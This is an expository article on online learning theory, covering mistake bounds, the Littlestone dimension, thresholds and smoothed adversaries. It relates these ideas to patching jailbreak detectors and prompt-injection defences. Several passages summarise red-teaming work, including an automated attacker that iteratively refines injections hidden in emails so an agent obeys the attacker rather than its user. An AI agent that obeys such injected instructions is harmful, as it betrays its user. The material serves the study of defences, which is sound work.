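# Smoothed and restricted adversaries in online learning, and whether red teams and users resemble them

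## The learning game and how errors are counted

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies prediction one case at a time. A learner receives an input, predicts its label, sees the true label, and may then change its prediction rule before the next input arrives. There is no separate training period, so early errors count as much as late ones. The usual measure of success is the total number of errors. The usual assumption about the inputs is the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them and their order to do the learner the most harm. Some very simple tasks are unlearnable under that assumption but easy when the inputs are independent random draws. Much recent work studies assumptions between these two.

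The mathematics is older than current AI systems, but it describes a familiar practice. A developer releases a model or filter, someone finds an input it handles wrongly, and the developer releases a corrected version.

### One round of the game

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) introduced the protocol still in use. For example, suppose a content filter screens messages to a chatbot. Each message arrives with a risk score of 1, 2 or 3, and the filter blocks every message that scores at or above a cut-off. One cut-off is correct, but the developers do not know which. The four candidates are 1, 2, 3 and 4, where a cut-off of 4 blocks nothing.

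| Rule | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off 1 | block | block | block |
| Cut-off 2 | allow | block | block |
| Cut-off 3 | allow | allow | block |
| Cut-off 4 | allow | allow | allow |

Suppose the filter starts with cut-off 3. A message with score 2 arrives, the filter allows it, and a reviewer reports that the filter should have blocked it. This round counts as one mistake. The report rules out cut-offs 3 and 4, so the developers move to cut-off 2. If the filter then allows a message with score 1 and the reviewer objects again, only cut-off 1 remains, and the filter makes no more mistakes.

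Real filters take text instead of a score, but some researchers describe them in the same form. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) treat the detection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) as a yes-or-no labelling task in which the mix of prompts changes over time but each prompt's correct label stays the same. On prompts from February to December 2023, a detector trained only on the first month went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5%. Weekly retraining cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An important difference from the game is that after the first month the detector retrained on its own predictions, whereas the learner in the game always receives the true label.

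### Patching as a learning game

A developer who patches a system usually hears about its failures but not about the cases it handled correctly. In theory, this missing feedback does little harm. Littlestone notes that any learner with a guaranteed limit on its mistakes can be converted into one that changes its rule only after a mistake, with the same limit.

Littlestone also connects the game to a second model, due to Dana Angluin, that looks even more like patching. In that model, the learner proposes a complete rule and is either told that it is right or given a counterexample, which is an input the rule labels wrongly. In software terms, the proposal is a release, the counterexample is a reported failure, and the update that produces the next proposal is a patch. Littlestone proves that a learner that makes at most M mistakes in the first model needs at most M + 1 proposals in the second,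 so after at most M patches nobody can find another failure.

How much a patch achieves depends on how far it generalises from the reported case. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured this for jailbreak filters. They took six attack strategies, showed the defence one successful example of each, had a language model write roughly a thousand imitations per strategy, and retrained the filter on them. The success rate of fresh attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered versions. The four-rule filter needs no imitations, because one report about score 2 also determines how to classify score 3. In the theory, the list of candidate rules makes this generalisation possible, so a developer who cannot write such a list needs another way to generalise from reports.

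OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a more recent account of such a loop. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find such injections, retrained the agent against each new class of successful attack, and shipped the updated agent. It expects to make attacks harder and more costly, but writes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In the terms of the game, OpenAI hopes the error rate will fall but does not expect errors to stop entirely.

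### Mistake bounds and regret

The candidate rules form the *hypothesis class*. Data are *realizable* if some rule in the class labels every input correctly. We assumed that one of the filter's four cut-offs was right, so its data were realizable. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the number of errors the learner can make on realizable data, whatever inputs the adversary picks and however long the game lasts.

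Any finite class has such a bound. The learner keeps a list of the rules that still fit everything it has seen and predicts with the majority of them. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so a learner that starts with N rules makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With four cut-offs, it makes at most two.

If no rule in the class is perfect, no fixed limit on errors can be guaranteed, so theorists use *regret*, which is the learner's errors minus those of the best single rule in the class over the same rounds. The adversary must still be restricted. Suppose the class contains only two rules, "always block" and "always allow", and the adversary chooses each true label after seeing the prediction. It can make the learner wrong in all T rounds, while one of the two rules is wrong in at most half of them, so the regret is at least T/2. Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, in *Agnostic Online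 Learning*, credit this observation to Thomas Cover and adopt the standard remedy, in which the adversary commits to the label before it sees the prediction and the learner may randomise.

Regret then grows roughly with the square root of T. If the labels in a long block of rounds are fair coin flips, no learner can expect to get more than half of them right, but the constant answer that turns out to suit the block best will beat half by roughly the square root of the block's length. For the four cut-offs, Ben-David and colleagues' bounds imply that a suitable adversary can force a regret of at least 50 over 10,000 rounds, and that a good learner can keep it to at most about 83. Over a million rounds, the bounds rise only tenfold, to 500 and about 833, so the regret per round falls tenfold.

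On realizable data, the best rule makes no errors, so regret equals the number of mistakes and one can compare the two kinds of guarantee directly. A learner with a mistake bound of M also satisfies a square-root guarantee once T passes M². The converse fails because errors can continue forever even if their total grows no faster than the square root of T, or even its logarithm. For a developer, a finite mistake bound means that patching eventually ends, while the weaker guarantees mean only that failures become rarer. But the finite bound depends on realizability. If every available rule is sometimes wrong, the bound gives no protection, and regret is the remaining measure.

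A finite mistake bound also doesn't limit how late the last mistake can come. Littlestone points out that an adversary can repeat one harmless input for as long as it likes before showing anything new. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, give an example from a related task, where a program sees strings from an unknown language and must produce new strings from that language. Suppose two candidate languages share n strings, and the adversary presents only shared strings until they run out. A careful program can also produce shared strings, and be right every time, until none remain. It then has to guess, so it makes at most one mistake, in round n + 1, and n can be arbitrarily large. A long stretch without failures is therefore weak evidence that the learner has found the right rule.

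### Two measures of a hypothesis class

The size of a class is a poor guide to how hard it is to learn. Suppose there are again four rules, but each blocks exactly one of four messages and allows the other three. A learner that allows every message until it errs will err only when the blocked message appears, and that error identifies the rule. It therefore makes at most one mistake, compared with two for the four cut-offs. Even some infinite classes have finite mistake bounds.

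The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With the four cut-offs, score 2 can receive either label, so the dimension is at least 1. Any two scores have four possible labellings, but no cut-off blocks the lower score and allows the higher one, so the dimension is exactly 1.

The *Littlestone dimension* is also based on which labellings the class permits, but each input can depend on the labels of the earlier ones. The inputs form a branching tree. The adversary presents the input at the top, and its true label determines which branch supplies the next. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom fits some rule in the class. For the cut-offs, a tree of depth two has score 2 at the top, followed by score 1 if the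 true label is "block" and score 3 if it is "allow". Each of its four paths fits a different one of the four cut-offs. A tree of depth three would need eight different rules, one for each path, so the Littlestone dimension is 2.

The adversary can use such a tree to force mistakes. It presents the input at the top, declares the learner's prediction wrong, follows the branch for the label it declared correct, and repeats this until it reaches the bottom. For every path, some rule in the class fits the labels, so the data stay realizable, and the number of mistakes equals the tree's depth.

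Littlestone also found a learner that never makes more mistakes than the dimension. For each input, it splits the surviving rules into those that label it yes and those that label it no, then predicts the label of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the full surviving set, because joining their trees under this input would then give a deeper tree than that dimension allows. So each mistake leaves a surviving set with a smaller dimension. Littlestone also constructs a class of nine rules on which a majority vote can make three mistakes, while his method never makes more than two.

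For deterministic learners on realizable data, then, the best possible mistake bound equals the Littlestone dimension exactly. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) stresses that the equality holds only in that setting. Randomising does not change the picture much, however. If the adversary follows a random path down the tree, every prediction has an even chance of being wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is still at least half the dimension. (The name came two decades after the idea; *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) traces it to the paper by Ben-David and colleagues.)

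When every input is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, past inputs are a fair sample of future ones, and the VC dimension determines how quickly the learner can tell good rules from bad. When an unrestricted adversary picks the inputs, the Littlestone dimension determines this instead. *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness* (Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin, 2026) states that achievable regret is of the order of √(VC dimension × T) in the first case and √(Littlestone dimension × T) in the second.

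The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension and can be far smaller. Littlestone's example is the cut-off filter with a finer scale. With 1,024 cut-offs, the VC dimension is still 1, but an adversary can force ten mistakes. If the cut-off can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Blanchard and colleagues remark that it is typically infinite for natural classes.

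### Adversaries that react, and adversaries with limits

So far the adversary has chosen each input directly. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) uses a more general protocol, in which the adversary chooses a probability distribution from a permitted family and the input is drawn at random from it. An *oblivious* adversary fixes all its distributions and labels before the game starts. An *adaptive* one chooses them round by round, after seeing the earlier inputs, labels and predictions. Regret compares the learner with the rule that has the fewest expected errors if the adversary is oblivious, and with the rule that made the fewest errors on the inputs actually drawn if it is adaptive.

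Both types occur in work on AI systems. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector, or at least do not write their prompts to evade it, which is close to an oblivious adversary. OpenAI built its automated attacker to be unusually adaptive. It drafts an injection, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the draft several times before finalizing it.

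The distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries makes no difference if the adversary is otherwise unrestricted and the learner is deterministic, because anyone who knows the learner's algorithm can work out its responses and write down the worst sequence before play begins. The distinction can matter a great deal when the adversary is restricted. Blanchard and Kpotufe describe settings in which learning is possible against oblivious adversaries and clearly harder against adaptive ones. They also prove that for linear classifiers, which include cut-offs, the same families of distributions are learnable against both.

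Their protocol includes both kinds of learning as extreme cases. If the permitted family contains a single distribution, the inputs are independent draws and a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. If it contains every distribution, including those that put all their weight on one input, the adversary is unrestricted and learning is possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. The best-studied case in between is the smoothed adversary, which cannot put too much probability on any small set of inputs.

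## Why thresholds defeat every learner against an unrestricted adversary

The cut-off filter has a small mistake bound because it has few cut-offs to choose from. Suppose instead that the risk score can be any number from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off can be any number above 0 and up to 1. A *threshold* is a rule that answers yes to scores at or above a cut-off and no to scores below it. An unrestricted adversary can make any learner of thresholds keep making mistakes forever.

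### The adversary's binary search

At any stage of the game, two numbers summarize what the learner knows: the floor, which is the highest input whose true label was no, and the ceiling, which is the lowest input whose true label was yes. The correct threshold lies above the floor and no higher than the ceiling. The inputs strictly between the floor and the ceiling form the *disagreement region*, where the thresholds consistent with past labels give different answers. Everywhere else these thresholds all give the same answer, so a learner that predicts it makes no mistake.

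The adversary therefore always presents an input from the disagreement region, waits for the prediction, and declares it wrong. The input becomes the new floor if its true label is no and the new ceiling if it is yes. Either way, some cut-offs remain between the floor and ceiling, so the data stay realizable. Here are four rounds in which the adversary always picks the midpoint.

| Round | Input | Prediction | True label | Cut-offs that still fit |
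|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | no | above 0.5, up to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | no | yes | above 0.5, up to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | no | yes | above 0.5, up to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | yes | no | above 0.5625, up to 0.625 |

The learner has made four mistakes in four rounds, and a cut-off of 0.6 fits all four labels. Different predictions would not have helped, because the adversary would have kept the other half of the region in each round where the prediction changed. The remaining region is 1/16 long and still has a midpoint, so the adversary can force a fifth mistake in the same way. After T rounds the region is 2^-T long, which is never zero.

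Littlestone proved his theorem for finite classes, where this search stops once a single cut-off is left, but on a continuous scale the search never stops. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) gives the corresponding infinitely deep tree and finds that a learner who could choose the order of the inputs would make at most two mistakes on this class. The learner therefore fails because the adversary controls which input comes next.

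### Learners that randomise

The adversary in the table sees each prediction before it declares the label. Suppose instead that it must fix everything before the game starts, and that the learner may toss coins. The adversary draws a cut-off uniformly at random from the interval and writes down its inputs: 0.5, the midpoint of whichever half contains the cut-off, the midpoint of whichever quarter contains it, and so on. Given everything the learner has seen, the cut-off is equally likely to lie in either half of the remaining interval, so every prediction is wrong with probability one half, as on the random path down a finite tree. Over 100 rounds the learner makes 50 mistakes on average, and fewer than 35 in only about one game in a thousand.

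The adversary in the table keeps changing which rule is correct, but in the random version a single cut-off is correct from the first round to the last. Even so, the learner's expected regret over T rounds is T/2, far above the square-root growth that is possible for finite classes. If the game never ends, the learner errs in half of the rounds with probability one. So for any learner, almost every cut-off on the interval has an order of inputs on which the learner makes infinitely many mistakes. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) starts from this failure on "arguably the simplest hypothesis class."

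On a finite scale, randomising can at best halve the worst-case number of mistakes. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, prove that the best learner achieves exactly half whenever the number of cut-offs is a power of two. For the four-rule filter, that means one expected mistake instead of two. On the continuous scale, the worst-case number is infinite, so halving it makes no difference.

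### What the infinite count hides

If a learner always places its cut-off at the midpoint of the disagreement region, each mistake removes at least half of the region, whatever the adversary presents. When the learner errs on an input at or above the midpoint, the true label is no, and everything up to that input leaves the region. When it errs below the midpoint, everything from that input upwards leaves. After 30 mistakes, the region has length at most 2^-30, or about one in a billion. The adversary can still choose an input inside it to force a 31st mistake, but if the next million inputs were uniform random draws, the chance that any of them fell inside would be less than 0.1%.

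By any practical standard this learner has found the right rule. The mistake count doesn't reflect that, because it is also infinite for a much worse learner. One such learner answers yes to every input above the highest one labeled no so far. The adversary can present 0.05, 0.075, 0.0875 and so on, halving the distance to 0.1 each time, and label every input no, so the learner errs every time. If the correct cut-off is 0.9, the learner's rule also stays wrong on at least 80% of the interval, however long the game lasts.

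In *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020) attribute the learner's endless mistakes to the adversary's unlimited precision in choosing inputs. The learner's region of uncertainty halves at each step, so the adversary must place each input more precisely than the last, which the rules of the game allow.

The learner makes far fewer mistakes when inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. If its predictions fit the labels it has seen, it can err in round n only when the newest input falls inside the disagreement region. That input must then be the closest of all n inputs to the cut-off on its own side. At most two inputs can be the closest on their side, and each input was equally likely to come last, so the chance of a mistake is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this gives fewer than 28 expected mistakes.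 *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) reports that no learner can improve on an error rate of order 1/n for every distribution. Mistakes therefore become rarer, but no fixed number limits them even with independent draws. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) calls the gap between this case and the worst case the main motivation for studying the settings in between.

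A learner with a lower worst-case mistake count can make more mistakes on average when the data are random. Daga and Ramu compared two learners for bands, which are rules that answer yes between two cut-offs and no elsewhere. On 4,095 points, an adversary can force 22 mistakes on the learner that is optimal in the worst case and 23 on a simpler one, which answers no until it sees its first yes and then searches for both ends of the band. When Daga and Ramu drew the band and the order of the points at random, the worst-case optimal learner averaged about 11 mistakes and the simpler one about 8.

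### Finite precision

One could object that the infinity arises only because the adversary can choose any real number. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the adversary must eventually run out of midpoints.

When there are only N points in order, the adversary can force log₂(N + 1) mistakes, rounded down, and no more. Daga and Ramu trace this result to Wolfgang Maass and György Turán. The N + 1 is the number of different thresholds that N points allow, counting the one that answers no everywhere. A 64-bit number can take 2^64 values, so the limit is 64 mistakes, one for each bit of precision, or about 32 on average if the learner randomises.

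For a single threshold, this objection is largely right. Sixty-four mistakes is a small total for a game of unlimited length, and not far above the 28 that a million independent draws allow. Some theorists would call it a success. Thresholds easily meet the standard for efficient learning in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024), which requires that the learner's mistakes and its running time per round both grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write down an input and the rule.

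The reply is weaker in two respects. First, the adversary still wins every round until the limit. A developer who released one patch a week against it would see every release fail for more than a year, and during that time couldn't tell whether the scale was finite or continuous.

The limit also grows as the rules become richer. By Daga and Ramu's formulas, an adversary can force 126 mistakes with a single band on 64-bit numbers, and 1,201 with a rule of at most ten bands. Once the scale is fine enough, doubling the number of points adds one mistake for every endpoint the rule may have. For rules that place a band on each of several separate scores, Daga and Ramu cite a result by Chen and Maass that the optimal bound grows in proportion to the number of scores times the logarithm of the points per score. With a thousand 64-bit scores, that product is 64,000, before any constant factor. Such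 a bound is finite, but it depends on how many digits the machine stores, unlike the bound of 2/n for independent draws.

### A separate limit for each target

Another reply keeps the class infinite but makes it countable, so that its rules could go in a numbered list. If the inputs and cut-offs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, the adversary can still force any number M of mistakes by running its binary search over the first 2^M cut-offs. No single mistake bound therefore holds for the whole class.

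Yet a learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes for each possible target. It starts with a cut-off of 1 and, after every mistake, moves up to the lowest cut-off that fits the labels so far. It never passes the correct cut-off, so if that is 1,000,000, it makes at most 999,999 mistakes. A quicker learner sets its cut-off at twice the highest input labelled no until it wrongly answers no, then takes a majority vote of the remaining cut-offs. It makes at most 40 mistakes on the same target.

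This is a *target-dependent* bound, unlike the *uniform* bounds discussed so far, which hold for every rule in the class at once. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) proves that target-dependent bounds exist exactly when the class can be split into countably many parts, each with finite Littlestone dimension. Any countable class qualifies, because each rule can be its own part, with dimension zero. Such a bound is less useful to a developer than a uniform one because it depends on the target, which the developer does not know, so nobody can say in advance how many patches will be enough.

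The guarantee also depends on whether the adversary must fix its target in advance. Thresholds with rational cut-offs are countable, and *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* uses them as an example of a class where the learner makes finitely many errors on each target, but no single bound holds for all targets. This assumes that the adversary has already chosen a rational cut-off. If it only has to keep the labels given so far consistent with some rational cut-off, it can halve the interval of possible cut-offs forever, converging on an irrational number and forcing an error in every round.

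Bousquet and colleagues and *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) give the criterion for this harder game. A learner can make only finitely many mistakes against every adversary exactly when the class has no Littlestone tree of infinite depth. Rational thresholds fail this criterion, but whole-number thresholds meet it even though their trees can have any finite depth, because the first yes label leaves only finitely many possible cut-offs.

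Working through a list of the rational cut-offs doesn't help a learner when the cut-off can be any real number. The random adversary defeats any given learner on almost every point in the interval, and the rational points have total length zero.

So the infinite number of mistakes does depend on the continuum, and on any actual machine the number for a single threshold is modest. But the adversary can still put the next input exactly where the surviving rules disagree, even if only one such input is left among 2^64. Requiring a gap between the inputs and the cut-off, known as a margin, would prevent this, as would limiting how much probability the adversary may concentrate in a small region.

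## What a smoothed adversary may do, and how many mistakes it can force on thresholds

The idea of limiting how precisely an adversary can aim comes from the study of algorithms that are slow in theory but fast in practice. The best-known example is the simplex method for linear programming, which means finding the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements. The method is fast on the problems people actually solve, but Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which its running time grows exponentially. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained the discrepancy in 2004 with *smoothed analysis*. In their model, an adversary picks the worst problem it can, the numbers in it are changed slightly at random, and the running time is averaged over those changes. By this measure the simplex method takes only polynomial time, so a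 small random error in the data usually makes a hard problem easy.

Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, remark that constructing a hard instance for an algorithm of this kind is difficult enough to justify its own research paper. For thresholds, however, the adversary easily finds bad inputs by binary search, but those inputs are fragile because they must be chosen precisely.

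### From running time to regret

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, applied smoothed analysis to the learning game. In their version, the adversary picks a point between 0 and 1 and its label, and random noise then moves the point but does not change the label. Spielman and Teng had studied one particular algorithm, whereas Rakhlin and colleagues asked whether any learner could keep its regret small. They argued that a real opponent does not have infinite precision, so a theory that assumes it may be too pessimistic.

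If the noise is uniform over a window of width γ, they prove that some learner of thresholds has an expected regret of at most

2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

Over a million rounds with γ = 10^-6, the bound is about 11,800 more mistakes than the best threshold makes, or roughly 1.2 per hundred rounds. The width of the noise has little effect on the bound because γ appears only inside a logarithm. Even if γ is e^-1000, which is too small for a computer's standard number format to represent, the bound over the same number of rounds is about 46,000.

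The logarithm comes from a counting argument. We divide the interval into T³/γ bins (10^24 in the first example). Each bin is so much narrower than the noise that the chance of any two of the million inputs sharing a bin is at most about one in a million. When no two inputs share a bin, thresholds at the bin edges produce every labelling that thresholds can produce on those inputs. The learner therefore effectively faces a finite class, and the regret for a finite class depends on the natural logarithm of its size, which is only about 55 for 10^24 bins.

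The argument for this result proves that a good learner exists without constructing one, and the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds even when some threshold fits every label. Block and Simchowitz (2022) note both limitations in *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions*. For this realizable case, they give what they describe as the first bound that is logarithmic in both the number of rounds and the precision of the adversary.

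### The definition of smoothness

Later work usually replaces the noise with a direct limit on concentration. The adversary chooses a probability distribution D, and the input is a random draw from it. Given a reference distribution μ and a number σ between 0 and 1, D is *σ-smooth* if

D(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every set of inputs A.

The adversary may not give any set of inputs more than 1/σ times its probability under the reference distribution, so a smaller σ gives the adversary more freedom. Haghtalab and colleagues use the uniform distribution as the reference, as do the calculations below unless otherwise stated.

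If σ = 1, no set may receive more than its reference probability. Since both distributions sum to 1, no set can receive less either. The adversary must therefore use the reference distribution, and the inputs are independent draws from it.

For σ below 1, the most concentrated choice on the interval is a uniform draw from a set of total length σ, such as a single window of that length. With σ = 10^-6, the adversary can give a smaller target of length 10^-8 a probability of at most 1%. Uniform noise of width γ produces a uniform draw from a window of width γ, so Rakhlin and colleagues' adversary is γ-smooth if the window stays inside the interval.

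A single point on the continuous interval has probability zero under the reference distribution, so a smooth adversary must also give it probability zero. The binary-search adversary, which presents exactly 0.5 and then exactly 0.75, is therefore not σ-smooth for any σ.

If a finite scale has n points that are equally likely under the reference distribution, an adversary with σ = 1/n may choose any one of them with certainty, so the definition excludes nothing. For example, an attacker who sends the same prompt from a list of 1,000 every time is smooth with σ = 1/1,000. Haghtalab and colleagues show that, for σ between 1/n and 1, the smooth distributions are exactly the mixtures of uniform draws from sets of at least σn points. On 64-bit numbers with σ = 10^-6, each set must contain at least 18 trillion numbers.

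σ means little unless we also know the reference distribution. For example, if the reference distribution gives one input a probability of 10%, an adversary with σ = 0.1 can present that input in every round.

### What smoothness permits

In each round, smoothness limits only how sharply the adversary may concentrate the distribution of the next input. The inputs can still be atypical, dependent on one another or chosen with bad intent.

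The adversary may be adaptive and may always choose the permitted distribution most likely to cause an error, so the inputs can be strongly correlated. For example, if the first input lands at 0.31, the adversary can draw all the later ones from a narrow window around 0.31. The definition doesn't require the distribution to have a particular shape, such as a bell curve, or to stay the same from one round to the next.

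The adversary also controls the labels. In the realizable game it can choose each label after seeing the prediction, as in the binary search, provided that some threshold fits them all. Rakhlin and colleagues explain why adversarial labels do less damage than adversarial inputs. When the inputs are independent draws from a known distribution, the worst possible labels cause at most twice as much regret as coin-flip labels can. In their analysis, the difficulty of the problem depends on how the adversary chooses the inputs.

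### Mistakes the adversary can force

How many mistakes can a σ-smooth adversary cause if some threshold fits all the labels and the learner again places its cut-off at the midpoint of the disagreement region?

At first, a smoothed adversary can force as many mistakes as an unrestricted one. If the interval is cut into 1/σ pieces of length σ, a uniform draw from any single piece is σ-smooth. The adversary can give every input in a piece the same label, so the draw's exact position within the piece doesn't matter. Haghtalab and colleagues use this construction to show that the smoothed game contains a worst-case game on 1/σ points. When σ = 10^-6, there are a million pieces, and the earlier formula for finite scales shows that the adversary can force 19 mistakes on a deterministic learner in the first 19 rounds.

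Haghtalab and colleagues (2020) describe a smoothed adversary as having bounded precision. Once the disagreement region is narrower than σ, the adversary cannot guarantee that the next input will fall inside it. If the region has length w, the probability that the next input falls inside it is at most w/σ. Each mistake by the midpoint learner removes at least half of the region, so it at least halves this limit. For σ = 10^-6, the limits are as follows.

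| Mistakes so far | Greatest possible length of the region | Greatest possible chance of a mistake in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | certain |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 95% |
| 25 | 0.00000003 | 1 in 34 |
| 30 | 10^-9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 40 | 10^-12 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 50 | 10^-15 | 1 in 1.1 billion |

Even an adversary that aims at the region in every round would typically need about a million rounds to cause the forty-first mistake.

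### The total over T rounds

We can use these probabilities to bound the expected total by assuming that the first log₂(1/σ) mistakes, rounded up, all happen. For σ = 10^-6 that is 20 mistakes, after which the region's length is at most σ. Let M be the number of mistakes beyond those 20. When M equals j, the region's length is at most σ/2^j, so the probability of a mistake in the next round is at most 1/2^j.

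It is easier to follow 2^M than M itself. A mistake raises 2^M from 2^j to 2^(j+1), a gain of 2^j. The probability of that gain is at most 1/2^j, so the expected gain in any round is at most 1. Since 2^M starts at 1, its expected value after T rounds is at most T + 1. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the expected value of M is at most log₂(T + 1). Altogether,

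expected mistakes ≤ log₂(1/σ), rounded up, + log₂(T + 1).

For σ = 10^-6 and a million rounds, both terms are about 20, and the total is about 40.

The argument also shows that, with 99% probability, the learner makes at most 46 mistakes. For M to reach 27, 2^M would have to reach 134 million, which is 134 times its largest possible expected value, and the chance of this is below 1%.

Block and Simchowitz prove a more general version, which they call the abstract decay lemma. It has two conditions. The inputs on which the learner would err must have a reference probability of at most R at the start, and every mistake must multiply this limit by some factor c below 1, or by less. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes over T rounds is at most

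4 ln(2TR/(σδ)) / ln(1/c) + (e − 1)/(1 − √c).

For the midpoint learner, R is 1 and c is 1/2. With the same σ and T, and δ = 0.01, the lemma gives a limit of about 196 mistakes. The direct argument gives 46 because it is specific to this learner, and Block and Simchowitz say they did not try to optimise their constants. Their lemma is useful beyond thresholds because it applies to any learner whose mistakes reliably shrink the set of inputs on which it can still be wrong.

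The midpoint works here because the reference distribution is uniform, so half the region's length has half its reference probability. With a different reference distribution, the learner can place its cut-off at the point that halves the region's reference probability, if it knows the distribution.

### A consistent learner can still do badly

A smoothed adversary can still force many mistakes on some learners whose rules always fit the past labels. One such learner, described earlier, answers yes to every input above the highest one labelled no so far. The adversary can draw the first input from the leftmost piece of length σ, the second from the next piece to the right, and so on, and label them all no. Each input lies above all the earlier ones, so the learner is wrong every time until the pieces run out after 1/σ rounds. With σ = 10^-6, it makes a million mistakes in a million rounds,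 while the midpoint learner's expected number of mistakes is at most 40.

Block and Simchowitz use nearly the same example to prove that fitting the past labels cannot in general guarantee fewer than about 1/σ mistakes. The adversary in their example does not need to be adaptive, because it can choose all its distributions before the game starts.

With independent draws, the limit of 2/n holds for every learner that fits the past labels because the inputs arrive in random order. A smoothed adversary can arrange the order, so each mistake may remove only a small part of the disagreement region. The learner therefore has to choose its rule so that every possible mistake removes a fixed fraction of what is left. Similarly, a developer needs each patch to settle a large share of the open cases, wherever the next failure turns up. Patches that fix little beyond the reported case are like a learner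 that only fits the past labels, and an adversary can find a new failure after each one.

### Why the mistakes never stop

The bound of about 40 is for a million rounds, and it rises with T. Even when the draws are independent (σ = 1), no learner can keep the number of mistakes below a fixed limit as T grows. The exact count for that case shows how slowly the mistakes accumulate.

Suppose the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly, and the cut-off is drawn uniformly before the game begins. In *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, Haussler, Kearns and Schapire score a learner by its average performance over randomly drawn targets. For thresholds, we can calculate the best possible score exactly.

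Before round t, the learner has seen t − 1 inputs, which divide the interval into t gaps. It knows which gap contains the cut-off, and within that gap every position is equally likely. Suppose the gap has length L. The new input lands in it with probability L. When it does, the best prediction is the one the midpoint learner makes, which is wrong with probability 1/4 on average: never at the edges of the gap, and half the time at its centre. The chance of a mistake is therefore L/4. The gap that contains the cut-off has an average length of 2/(t + 1), because a random cut-off is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. So the chance of a mistake in round t is 1/(2(t + 1)), and adding this up over T rounds gives

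(H(T + 1) − 1)/2 expected mistakes, where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

Over a million rounds this is about 6.7 mistakes. It grows like half the natural logarithm of T, so multiplying T by a thousand adds about 3.5 mistakes. No learner can do better on average, because the calculation uses the best prediction in every round.

| Rounds | Unrestricted adversary, any deterministic learner | Smoothed adversary with σ = 10^-6, midpoint learner (upper bound) | Independent uniform draws, best learner |
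|---|---|---|---|
| one thousand | 1,000 | 30 | 3.2 |
| one million | 1,000,000 | 40 | 6.7 |
| one billion | 1,000,000,000 | 50 | 10.2 |
| one trillion | 1,000,000,000,000 | 60 | 13.6 |

With probability one, the learner never stops making mistakes. This doesn't follow from the growing average alone, because rare runs with a great many mistakes could push the average up even if the learner usually stopped making them. But after each mistake, the cut-off is again equally likely to be anywhere in its gap, and the inputs that land in the gap are again uniform draws from it. The rest of the game is therefore a smaller copy of the whole game, apart from the waiting time between relevant inputs. If the learner had a positive chance of making no further mistakes, it would have that same chance after every mistake, and the expected total would be finite. The expected total is infinite, so that chance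 must be zero.

A smoothed adversary can cause more mistakes than uniform draws. Block and Simchowitz prove that, for every learner, some realizable σ-smooth adversary forces at least order log(T/σ) mistakes in expectation. The upper bound for the midpoint learner has the same order, so no learner can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor.

Smoothness thus makes thresholds learnable again in the sense that failures become increasingly rare, but the need for patching never ends. For a filter that receives a million messages a day and faces an adversary with σ = 10^-6, the bound on expected mistakes is 40 by the end of the first day and 50 by the end of the thousandth.

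On an actual machine, the limit of 64 mistakes for 64-bit numbers still applies, but finite precision alone lets the adversary force a mistake in each of the first 64 rounds. Smoothness with σ = 10^-6 makes mistakes rare after about the first 20, though it does not stop them entirely. The smoothed bound stays below 64 until the game has lasted about 18 trillion rounds.

### Noise in many dimensions

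So far an input has been a single number. If it is a list of n numbers, the same amount of noise corresponds to a much smaller σ. In an example from Block and Simchowitz, an adversary chooses any point in a ball of radius 1, and uniform noise then moves it by a distance of at most ε. The final input is therefore drawn uniformly from the ball of radius ε around that point. In n dimensions, this ball has ε^n times the volume of the larger one, so the adversary is smooth with σ = ε^n.

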